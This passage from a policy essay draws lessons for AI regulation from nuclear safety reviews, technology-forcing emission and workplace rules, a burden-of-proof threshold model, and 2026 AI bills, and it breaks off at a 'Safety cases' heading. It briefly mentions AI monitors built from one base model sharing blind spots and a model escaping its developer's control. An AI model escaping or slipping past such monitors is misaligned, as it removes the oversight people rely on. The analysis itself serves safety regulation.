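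For general-purpose models, the European Commission is the closest equivalent to a drug regulator. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from developers and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can request access to the model, including its source code, and can order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. But a company doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the evaluation may come after millions of people are using it.

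China's 2023 rules require a security assessment for public chatbots that could influence public opinion, and companies must explain their training data to inspectors. These checks mostly concern illegal content. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not let the state order a new test. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have tested many models, but have depended on developers' consent.

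A regulator that cannot demand data can still decide how much weight to give the claims of a company that withholds it. It could announce in advance that it will treat a claim that a safety measure is infeasible as unsupported unless the company gives the regulator's staff the raw results and enough access to repeat the main test.

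## Nuclear safety advice

Unlike drug regulators, nuclear regulators can rarely demand a full trial, because melting a full-sized reactor to test its safeguards would be too dangerous. They have had to judge safeguards from small-scale tests, calculations and expert opinion, and many of the experts worked for the companies that built or owned the plants.

### The hearings on emergency core cooling

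Water carries heat away from a reactor's fuel. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes as steam. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps producing heat and will melt unless more water reaches it. Leeper (1973), president of the company that ran reactor safety tests in Idaho, described how emergency cooling should prevent melting. Steam surrounds the fuel, and the fuel gets hotter. As the pressure falls, tanks of pressurised water empty into the supply lines, and some of it reaches the core.

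Experts had long disputed whether that portion would be large enough. In 1966 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of outside specialists, reviewed plans for the Indian Point 2 plant near New York. According to an NRC record of the case, the committee wanted emergency systems that could deliver more water.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. According to Idaho National Laboratory's own history, the AEC's regulatory staff had little confidence in the power companies' untested backup systems but had no research budget of their own. Industry did much of the testing. Leyse (2018), in *NRC Cherry-Picking in the Post-Fukushima Era*, points out that the AEC paid Westinghouse and General Electric to test the emergency cooling of reactors they had designed.

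In early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small tests called Semiscale. They heated a nine-inch model of a reactor core with electricity, let the water escape through a simulated break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

The reactor makers correctly objected that a nine-inch core was a poor model of a power reactor, but their own case rested on computer programs that nobody had checked against a large reactor either. In a meeting record held by the NRC, Morris Rosen, an AEC safety reviewer, reported that some of the best people at the Idaho contractor thought the existing programs were inadequate for big reactors. He added that the programs could not predict what would happen after a large break in a pipe carrying cool water to the core. The makers' objection to small tests also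 meant that such tests could not show that the cooling would work.

#### What cross-examination added

The AEC issued interim rules in June 1971 and held public hearings on them, with breaks, from January 1972 to July 1973. About 60 environmental groups jointly opposed the rules. Their lawyer, Myron Cherry, had technical help from Henry Kendall, a physicist, and Daniel Ford, an economist, both of the Union of Concerned Scientists.

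According to Idaho National Laboratory, Semiscale scientists travelled to Washington for the hearings. The AEC's official view was that its interim rules were adequate. But when the groups questioned scientists from the government's Idaho and Oak Ridge laboratories, several said they doubted the calculations behind the rules. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge named colleagues who shared his concerns. In internal papers that came out at the hearings, Rosen and another AEC reviewer had warned that nobody could predict the cooling system's performance well enough to license reactors on that basis.

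As at an FDA committee meeting, the listeners could rely on others to find the flaws. The questioners knew enough to ask the right people what they thought, and the AEC's own employees and contractors criticised its rules in their answers. Even an official who knew nothing about steam could see that the AEC's specialists did not share its confidence.

#### The rule

In December 1973 the AEC replaced its interim rules. A company now had to calculate what would happen after a pipe break and show that the metal tubes holding the fuel would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), 100°F lower than the interim limit. The new rules also limited how much of the metal could oxidise and how much hydrogen that reaction could produce.

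The AEC told companies which pessimistic assumptions to use where the evidence was weak, without deciding who was right about the physics. For example, companies had to assume 20% more leftover heat than the standard estimate. For breaks like the one in the Semiscale tests, they also had to assume that any emergency water injected while steam was blocking its path was lost.

Better evidence did not arrive until December 1978, when LOFT, a larger Idaho facility with a real nuclear core, ran its first nuclear test of a major pipe break. The facility had fallen far behind schedule. In the test, emergency water reached the core, and the fuel stayed cooler than the pessimistic calculations predicted. In 1988 the regulator began to accept realistic calculations, provided that companies accounted for the uncertainty in them.

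So the laboratory scientists were right that nobody had shown the cooling would work, but anyone who concluded that it would fail was probably wrong. The rule allowed for both possibilities. A regulator could treat a disputed AI safeguard similarly, by letting a company rely on it only as far as tests support and requiring the company to assume that the untested part fails.

### The Reactor Safety Study

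The hearings covered what would happen after a large pipe broke, but not how often one would break. A 1957 government study had estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC relied on a poll of experts for its view that such an accident was very unlikely. At the time, few people thought anyone could calculate the probability.

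In 1972 the AEC commissioned a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try. In 1975 a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over the AEC's regulatory work and published the result. People call it the Reactor Safety Study, the Rasmussen report or WASH-1400, its document number.

#### How the study built a probability

No commercial reactor had melted down, so the team split each possible accident into smaller failures for which it had data or could make an estimate. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches forward according to which safety systems work. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backward to its possible causes, joining them with "and" if the system fails only when all of them happen and "or" if any one is enough.

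Suppose a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years, and cooling then fails only if both pumps fail. If each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The chance of a break with no cooling is then 1 in 100 million per year.

The pumps may not be independent, because a single fire or a careless maintenance crew could disable both. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both, the chance of losing both is

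0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011

The accident is now about 11 times as likely, although neither pump has become less reliable. Engineers call this a common cause failure. An AI company that runs two monitors on a model faces the same problem if it built both from the same base model, because both may miss the same things.

When the Rasmussen team had too little data on failures with a shared cause, it sometimes estimated the lowest and highest plausible probabilities and took a value between them. For the two pumps, the lowest probability that both fail is 1 in 10,000, if the failures are independent, and the highest is 1 in 100, if the pumps always fail together. The geometric mean is 1 in 1,000, a compromise that nothing about the pumps shows to be correct.

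The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and estimated that its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five either way. Most readers saw only the short Executive Summary, part of which answered questions such as "Can a nuclear power plant explode like an atom bomb?" In its press release, the NRC said a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident.

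#### The Lewis review

Representative Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings over the study, especially its summary. In 1977 the commission appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group included both critics and defenders of the study. It reported in September 1978, in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

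The reviewers could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated". The study often had little data, its team could not properly measure common-cause failures, and some of its statistical methods were wrong. Nobody can be sure that a fault tree includes every way a system might fail, and the reviewers were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed.

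Other errors, such as giving operators no credit for improvising, made the study too pessimistic. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed how a common cause can defeat several safeguards and how people can make up for it. A worker started the fire while checking for air leaks with a candle. It burned the cables of many safety systems at once, but the operators found other ways to get water to the core.

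The operating record was too short to show how large the risk was. The largest commercial reactors had run for a total of about 300 years without a core melting. If the true rate of meltdowns were 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of such a record would be 98.5%. If the rate were ten times higher, the chance would still be 86%. The first chance is only about 1.1 times the second, so the record was very weak evidence for the lower rate.

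Lewis and colleagues still called fault trees and event trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more. Engineers could use the method to find which failures mattered most, even when it could not give a reliable estimate of total risk. It had already exposed a faulty valve arrangement, which engineers then corrected. One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, dissented in a footnote, doubting that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the risk of a core meltdown was far below the upper limit implied by operating experience.

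Reviewers also found the study so hard to follow that outside experts could not check it properly, and its staff had ignored or evaded some good criticisms of the draft. A regulator who applied Anderson's test of whether experts answer their critics would have had reason to doubt the study before anyone had checked its statistics. But the staff had received more than 1,800 pages of comments of very uneven quality, and the reviewers thought the many irrational attacks had helped give part of the NRC's staff a "siege mentality".

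Harold Lewis said on *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty. Industry's replies were mixed. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's estimate of average risk was probably 12 times too high, but also that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which power companies fund, concluded that the bounds were not necessarily "greatly" understated, according to the journal article *WASH-1400* (1981). Power companies gained from a lower estimate of risk, so the admission that the error bars were too small is stronger evidence than the claim that the average was too high.

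#### The NRC withdraws its support

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the review's findings. In a policy statement, it withdrew any past endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall accident risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method. Stephen Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer, later circulated the statement to a licensing appeal board.

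NRC staff had meanwhile searched for decisions that depended on the study and found many mentions of it, but only three cases that needed reconsideration. In one, a consultant to the reactor safeguards committee had worried about backup electrical power, and the staff had used the study to support their view that existing protection was adequate. The staff also admitted in their memo that most NRC letters about the study had not properly described its uncertainty.

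Ten weeks after the policy statement, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped, and a relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Emergency cooling started, but the operators misread the situation and turned it down. The Rasmussen team had identified minor disturbances, small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, and the Lewis review had criticized the NRC for paying them too little attention.

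The accident did not refute the study's estimate, because one melted core in a few hundred reactor-years could have been bad luck. The world's power reactors have since run for a total of roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have had severe meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the study's central estimate, though the comparison is crude because the study covered only American designs.

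Regulators should therefore ask for the parts of a risk estimate as well as the total. Even if a company misjudges the overall chance that its model will help someone build a weapon, it might correctly identify one weak safeguard as the source of most of that risk.

### Two answers for the same sites

By the 1980s, the NRC was asking how often earthquake shaking at each plant would exceed a given strength. Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, and geologists disagreed about where they might strike. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied the question for the NRC, and EPRI studied it for the power companies. The National Academies trace both studies to advice from the US Geological Survey, which had changed its view of the region's earthquake risk.

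The studies covered many of the same sites, consulted some of the same experts and made broadly similar assumptions. But according to NRC guidance, their average estimates of the hazard differed significantly. Livermore's were generally higher, mainly because of how each study handled uncertainty about the experts' models.

One of Livermore's five experts on ground motion used a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others' models. A single expert can greatly change an average. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is still 1 in 100,000, but the average is about 1 in 4,800, or 21 times as high. EPRI chose a small set of ground-motion models and weighted them, so no individual had as much influence on that part of its answer.

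An expert whose estimate is far from the others' may have misunderstood the question, or may be the only one to have noticed a real danger. A regulator who drops unusual estimates will never be warned of a danger that most of the panel missed, but simply averaging them in can let one mistake determine the result. When Livermore questioned its experts again in the early 1990s, taking more care to establish what they meant, its averages fell much closer to EPRI's. This showed that part of the original gap had come from the procedure rather than from knowledge about earthquakes.

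### The SSHAC procedure

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then jointly funded the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to propose a better method. Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis review, chaired it. The committee's *Recommendations for probabilistic seismic hazard analysis* appeared in 1997, and people still call the procedure SSHAC.

Under SSHAC, a person may not argue for a model and judge it at the same time. A proponent defends a particular model, as scientists normally do. An evaluator must consider every credible model, including those of rivals, and weight each according to the evidence. An NRC glossary defines an evaluator as someone able to assess the relative credibility of several competing hypotheses. A proponent may become an evaluator, but must then stop advocating. A separate panel reviews the process throughout and can object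 if the evaluators ignore a serious view.

Evaluators aim to represent the centre, body and range of the technically defensible interpretations, meaning the best estimate, the spread of mainstream views and the more extreme views that evidence still supports. They do not have to agree on one model. An outlying model stays in the analysis if its proponent can defend it, but the evaluators must justify its weight in writing.

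The organisers choose among four levels of study:

| Level | Who weighs the models | How they learn about them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team | From data and published research |
| 2 | A small team | They also question the people who built the models |
| 3 | A larger team | Proponents present and debate their models at a series of workshops |
| 4 | Several evaluators or teams, working separately | The same workshops, with a facilitator who combines their assessments |

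For an AI safeguard such as unlearning, company engineers and their critics could act as proponents, and specialists with no method of their own to defend could act as evaluators. An engineer who says the method will never be robust would have to defend that view to someone who had broken it and someone who had repaired it. The regulator would receive a range of judgments and the reasons for them, rather than a vote.

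#### Results and cost

The NRC has made the procedure its standard approach. An NRC research report says that analysts have consistently applied it to models of earthquake sources and ground motion since 1997. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the NRC told American plants to reassess their earthquake hazards, and the plants used models from Level 3 studies.

It is much harder to show that the answers are more accurate. An earthquake estimated to occur once in 10,000 years will probably not occur in time to test the estimate, and SSHAC does not score experts on seed questions. SSHAC's popularity shows that regulators and companies accept the process, not that its results are accurate. The National Academies panel that reviewed the original report had reservations about how it treated uncertainty. The panel also complained that the committee claimed to have learned from many earlier studies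 but cited only Livermore's and EPRI's.

One of the largest early studies covered Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the government planned to bury nuclear waste. Six teams of three experts assessed earthquake sources, and seven other experts assessed ground motion. For extremely rare earthquakes, the combined results implied shaking so violent that some scientists doubted whether the rock could transmit it. The experts' ranges were defensible for ordinary cases, but the calculation extended them to cases where physical limits mattered. The careful procedure did not prevent this. Researchers had to look for physical evidence, such as old, precariously balanced rocks that strong shaking would have toppled.

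Taking part in a workshop doesn't guarantee that an expert will have influence. In *Opening Testimony of Dr. Peter Bird*, Bird (2024), a geophysicist, describes presenting results at a 2012 workshop that PG&E sponsored on its Diablo Canyon plant in California. He has since argued that the company's analysis gave too little weight to one type of fault. An official who can't judge the geology can at least look up how the evaluators answered him.

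A Level 1 study may need only a few people and several months. Level 3 and 4 studies usually take years and can cost millions of dollars. The Level 3 study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States ran from 2008 to 2011, but dozens of plants could then share its model. AI regulators would need to save in a similar way, for example by running one study on a type of safeguard that many companies use.

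### The reactor safeguards committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had asked for more cooling water at Indian Point, is permanent, unlike a SSHAC panel. Congress wrote it into law in 1957 and allows it up to 15 members. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page, its duty is to advise on the hazards of reactors and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate. It questions companies and NRC staff, mostly in public, and publishes its advice, but the commission makes the decision.

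The safeguards committee's independence has depended partly on choosing what to examine. It could start its own reviews of general safety problems, while an FDA committee answers the questions the agency asks it.

That power may soon end. In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, the White House (2025) told the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and to focus its reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. On 17 November 2026, the NRC published a rule to carry this out. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026), the rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by 17 December.

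Under the rule, the committee would no longer automatically review applications to extend a reactor's licence, though the commission could still ask it to. It would need the commission's approval to start a general review, and would stop its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, welcomes the change. He argues that the committee had become a second regulator, repeating work that full-time staff had already done and delaying projects at the companies' expense. He writes for investors in nuclear companies, but he relays the NRC's estimate of the saving, which is 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel for each of 85 expected renewals. That is about two weeks of one person's work per renewal, which is not much for a second opinion. Ending the research reviews would save much more, at 73,100 hours.

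In Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the chairmen of the NRC and its advisory committee both support the rule. The NRC's Ho Nieh said it "focuses that expertise where it matters most", and the committee's Greg Halnon said it reflected the committee's mission. Halnon's support counts for less because the commission appoints the committee's members.

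The committee would keep its role in licensing new reactors, so it could still raise a concern like the one about Indian Point. It also still comments on broad policy. In July 2026, after limiting its review to novel issues, it wrote to the NRC generally supporting the agency's overhaul of licensing and offering detailed comments. The greater loss would be in areas that nobody in charge considers novel. The Three Mile Island accident, for example, began with an ordinary pump failure and a stuck valve. Advisers are less likely to find a problem the regulator has overlooked if the regulator decides which questions they may ask.

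### Where the comparison breaks down

Reactor engineers work with fixed physical laws and have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and cables fail. An AI regulator has much less to put into a fault tree. Developers replace their models within months, and a failure rate measured on one model may not apply to the next. A Level 3 study might not be finished before the model it covers is replaced.

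The Rasmussen team left sabotage out of its calculations because it had no sound way to estimate the probability. There is also no sound way to estimate much of the risk from AI misuse, so an official should be suspicious of any small, exact number for it.

AI regulators have one advantage over the AEC, which had to argue about a nine-inch core because it could not break a full-sized reactor. Testers can attack a full-sized AI model thousands of times in a closed setting before the public uses it. A company that offers only calculations or small-scale results as evidence that a safeguard against misuse works should have to explain why it hasn't tested the real system.

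## Who must prove that a safeguard is feasible

A company that has to explain why it hasn't tested its safeguard bears part of the burden of proof. Deciding who bears that burden can matter more than deciding which experts are right, because a regulator can often choose sensibly while the experts still disagree. To do so, it needs a rough probability that the safeguard is feasible and an idea of how bad each possible mistake would be.

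### The threshold for a mandate

Suppose a rule requiring a safeguard gains *B* if the safeguard is feasible and loses *C* if it is not, compared with having no rule. If the probability of feasibility is *p*, the rule is worth imposing when its expected gain exceeds its expected loss:

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, so the condition is

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

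If *B* is 9 and *C* is 1, the threshold is 10%. An official can then impose the rule even if the experts who call the safeguard infeasible are probably right, as long as there is more than a 10% chance they are wrong. If the numbers are reversed, the threshold is 90%, and the official should wait for strong evidence that the safeguard is feasible.

An official can also use the threshold to judge when more testimony would be useful. Suppose an official is 75% confident that a safeguard is feasible, and an expert then says it is not. If the testimony has a likelihood ratio of 4, the official's confidence falls to 43%, still far above the 10% threshold. Only testimony with a ratio of more than 27 would change the decision.

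*B* should include only the improvement over what companies would have done anyway, minus the cost of compliance. *C* includes money wasted on failed attempts, useful products that companies delay or withdraw, and damage to the regulator's credibility. Companies and campaigners will dispute these figures too, but they will often be disagreeing about how much a harm matters, and officials can decide that for themselves.

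### Making a mistake less costly

A regulator can often lower *C* by adding a waiver for companies that have tried and failed to comply, or a review date that lets it relax the standard before companies have spent most of the money. The figures below are invented.

| Design of the rule | *B* | *C* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Waivers for companies that tried and failed | 8 | 4 | 33% |
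| Waivers and an early review | 8 | 1 | 11% |

These provisions can also reduce *B*, because some companies will apply for a waiver instead of trying to comply. If easy waivers cut both *B* and *C* to 4, the threshold goes back up to 50%. Waivers lower the threshold only if they reduce *C* by a larger proportion than *B*.

A pilot lets the regulator test whether a safeguard works before requiring it. Suppose *B* and *C* are both 9 and the chance of feasibility is 30%. Imposing the rule at once has an expected value of 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 9 = −3.6, so doing nothing is better. With a reliable pilot, the regulator can impose the rule only if the safeguard works. If running the pilot subtracts 0.5, the expected value is 0.3 × 9 − 0.5 = 2.2. A real pilot would sometimes give the wrong answer, and the amount subtracted includes any harm that happens during the delay.

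### What American courts require

American courts have reviewed many predictions about feasibility because Congress has often allowed or ordered technology-forcing rules, which set standards that industry cannot yet meet. In 1967 a cabinet secretary told senators that pollution control for cars had meandered "until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". Two years later, the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay such technology. In 1970 Congress ordered that cars from the 1975 model year emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models. A carmaker could ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a one-year delay, but had to show, among other things, that effective technology was not available.

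#### International Harvester

The EPA refused to grant the delay, and the companies challenged its decision. They largely won in the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington. Carmakers and their suppliers had tested 500 vehicles. Only one met the limits, and none had run for the 50,000 miles over which a car had to comply. The EPA nevertheless predicted that the companies could succeed, using the formula

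emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

To predict hydrocarbon emissions from Ford's cars at 50,000 miles, the EPA multiplied their emissions at 4,000 miles by 0.80, which meant that the exhaust would get cleaner as the car aged. The National Academy of Sciences had used a factor of 2.5. If a car emitted 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, its predicted emissions at 50,000 miles would be 0.24 grams per mile with the EPA's factor and 0.75 with the Academy's. The limit was 0.41, so the car would pass only with the EPA's factor. General Motors had not tested its cars with the converter that the EPA preferred, so the agency assumed that the converter would work as well on them as it had on other companies' cars, mainly Fords.

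The court divided the burden of proof according to who had the information. The companies had to produce their test results, and they did. The EPA then had to show that its prediction method was reliable enough to outweigh those results. It could count on future engineering improvements, but it had to give reasons for expecting them.

The judges also said that the standard of proof should depend on which mistake would be worse. An EPA official, George Allen, had argued at the hearing that the agency should refuse the delay because it could relax the rule later if nobody could meet it. If the agency granted the delay and the technology turned out to exist, he said, it probably couldn't make up the lost year.

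The court thought this overlooked how relaxing the limit late would harm Ford, which seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If Ford built cleaner cars that performed worse, and the agency then relaxed the limit for its rivals, Ford would suffer for having complied. The Academy had also found that a one-year delay would add little pollution, because the 1974 limits were already fairly strict. In the terms used above, *B* was small and *C* was large, so the EPA needed strong evidence. The judges sent the decision back to the agency, but they approved of "safety valves" such as waivers, which make it fairer to enforce a strict rule.

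An AI regulator could harm the most diligent developer in the same way by waiving a requirement just before the deadline. It can reduce this risk by reviewing the requirement before companies commit themselves, or by charging those that miss it. Since 1977, American law has let some makers of heavy engines pay a penalty meant to remove the advantage of not complying.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but said he did not know enough about the engineering to judge the EPA's statistics. He wanted the court to make the agency let informed opponents challenge its methods before the agency decided. FDA committees and nuclear hearings provide a similar kind of challenge, and officials who can't check a prediction themselves can insist on it too.

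#### The diesel case

Eight years later, in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1981), the D.C. Circuit accepted a prediction with less evidence behind it. The EPA had limited soot from diesel cars to 0.20 grams per mile, starting with the 1985 model year. The agency predicted that companies would comply by using a "trap-oxidizer", a filter that periodically burns off the soot it collects. The most durable one reported to the agency had lasted 12,800 miles, about a quarter of the distance required.

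The court held that the EPA had to do three things:

- answer any theoretical objections to the device;
- identify the main steps needed to perfect it;
- give plausible reasons for believing that companies could complete each step in time.

The EPA did not have to solve every engineering problem in advance. The judges asked for less proof than in 1973 because production was still years away. Companies had time to improve the filter, and the agency could relax the limit before they committed to a design.

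General Motors told the EPA that it was "totally impossible to specify when a successful system will be developed". This meant only that nobody could predict the date, and it left open whether a working soot trap could be built. The company had also called trap-oxidizers the most promising kind of soot trap and acknowledged that production for 1985 was possible. The court counted the industry's own forecasts in the EPA's favour.

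In *National Petrochemical & Refiners Ass'n v. EPA* (2002), the D.C. Circuit applied the same test to stricter emission limits for diesel trucks. The court added that companies can't defeat a technology-forcing rule merely by showing that current technology is inadequate.

A regulator could also apply a version of this test to companies. A developer that calls a safeguard infeasible would have to name the step that engineers can't complete in time and explain why. Other specialists could then respond to a specific claim.

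#### Workplace safety

The law on toxic substances at work requires the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to protect workers "to the extent feasible". In a 1980 case about lead, the D.C. Circuit held that OSHA must show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm can meet the limit in most of its operations. The limit is then presumed feasible, but an employer can avoid a penalty by proving that it can't comply in a particular operation. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court read "feasible" as "capable of being done" and did not require OSHA to show that the benefits outweighed the costs.

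When regulators judge feasibility by the typical firm, one backward company can't block a rule. The exception for particular operations also matters. Resources' *Environmental rule making in action* notes that pollution controls that work well in one climate or with one raw material may not work at all with another. A filter for harmful requests might work in English and fail in Yoruba, and a regulator could grant an exception for Yoruba without dropping the whole rule.

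### What happened to the rules

After the 1973 ruling, the EPA delayed the car emission limits by a year but set interim limits strict enough that most new American cars had catalytic converters in 1975. After further delays, the original hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, and carmakers generally met them. So the companies were right that they couldn't make the whole change by 1975, but wrong if they meant it would never be practical. Honda had already shown the EPA a small car that met the 1975 limits with a redesigned engine and no converter.

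The vinyl chloride limit succeeded much faster. In 1974, after workers had died of a rare liver cancer, OSHA cut the limit for this plastics ingredient in factory air from 500 parts per million to 1. Manufacturers called the new limit unattainable, and an industry study estimated that around two million jobs were at risk. Most plants complied within a few years, partly by sealing leaks and recovering gas they had previously lost. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment later estimated the cost at less than $300 million, whereas OSHA's consultants had predicted about $1 billion.

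The prediction about diesel filters proved too optimistic. In 1984 the EPA postponed the soot limit from the 1985 to the 1987 model year because the filters were not ready. Mercedes-Benz did sell cars with these filters, called trap-oxidizers, but many failed and the company had to replace them. The agency's predictions for diesel trucks were more accurate. Soot filters were ready on time in 2007, although most manufacturers eventually controlled nitrogen oxides with a different technology than the EPA had expected.

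California's electric-car mandate is the best-known case of a regulator backing down. In 1990 the state required 2% of the cars the largest carmakers sold there in 1998 to produce no exhaust, rising to 10% in 2003. A panel of battery experts concluded in 1995 that suitable batteries would not be ready, and the next year the state dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002. It later weakened the 2003 requirement too. Carmakers who said the 1998 deadline was infeasible were right. But by 2023 about a quarter of new cars sold in California were zero-emission models, so anyone who said the requirement could never be met was wrong.

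Supporters of a new mandate tend to cite catalytic converters and vinyl chloride, while opponents cite California, but neither set of examples shows how often mandates succeed. Even a complete list of adopted rules would leave out proposals that officials dropped as infeasible.

#### Predicted and actual costs

In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared the predicted and actual costs of 28 rules, mostly American environmental and workplace rules. Predicted total costs were too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3.

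For EPA and OSHA rules, predictions of unit costs, such as the cost of removing one tonne of pollution, were often accurate, and the errors were about as likely to be too low as too high. Total costs were often lower than predicted because the rules achieved less than expected, partly because some companies did not comply. Regulators should therefore not take lower total costs as evidence that unit costs will also be lower than predicted. Suppose a regulator expects a rule to remove 100 tonnes at $10 each, but it removes only 60. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $600, but each tonne still costs $10 to remove, and the public gets only 60% of the expected benefit.

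New technology made some rules cheaper than predicted, especially those that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, and let companies choose their own methods. This is a reason to specify what an AI safeguard must achieve rather than how to build it. However, the study mostly tested official predictions, so it provides little evidence of how much companies exaggerate costs. It also included only rules whose actual costs someone had measured, and those rules may not be typical.

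### The burden of proof in American AI bills

In ordinary civil cases, the side with the burden of proof must usually show that its claim is more likely than not. A regulator held to this standard would have to show that a safeguard was more than 50% likely to be feasible, even when a 10% chance would justify the rule. If companies instead had to prove infeasibility to the same standard, they would win whenever the probability of feasibility fell below 50%, so the threshold would stay at about 50%. To match a threshold of 10%, companies would have to show that infeasibility was at least 90% likely. But the burden also decides who loses when nobody has good evidence, which gives that side a reason to pay for tests.

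In September 2026, US senators were discussing a law that would put much of the burden on AI companies. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks" (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The commerce secretary could demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test their products (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*).

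Rozen could not establish what would count as "reasonable". Companies would surely argue that a step nobody can take is unreasonable, so disputes about feasibility would continue. But the company would have to produce the evidence, as the carmakers did in 1973. The proposal was unlikely to succeed, since President Trump had suggested that existing powers were enough. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

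#### Anthropic's draft

A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress would put more of the burden of proof on the government. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

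*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that, under the draft bill, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

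The threshold formula shows why this omission matters. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $1 billion in damage, and blocking any model costs $100 million. Blocking a dangerous model gains $900 million and blocking a safe one loses $100 million, so the government should act if *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous, exceeds 10%. A court that considered only the cost of blocking would never block a model. A real court would probably not go that far, because the government would have to prove a serious danger before the court could consider an order. But if the court required the danger to be more likely than not, it would allow a model with a 40% chance of causing $1 billion in damage to stay on the market.

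One argument for making the government prove its claims is that a court can then stop officials who misuse a power to block products, for example to punish a company they dislike. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience of being targeted by the executive branch. He also thinks its provisions on company security are good. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the draft included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". But Anthropic would be subject to the law it drafted, so officials should judge the text and give little weight to the company's reputation for caution.

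Anthropic's draft and its main rival, the FRONTIER Act, differ on who may check a company's evidence. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require independent audits, risk-management plans and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, and the companies they evaluated could pay them. Stanciuc reports that the lawyer Charlie Bullock warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws.

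### Safety cases

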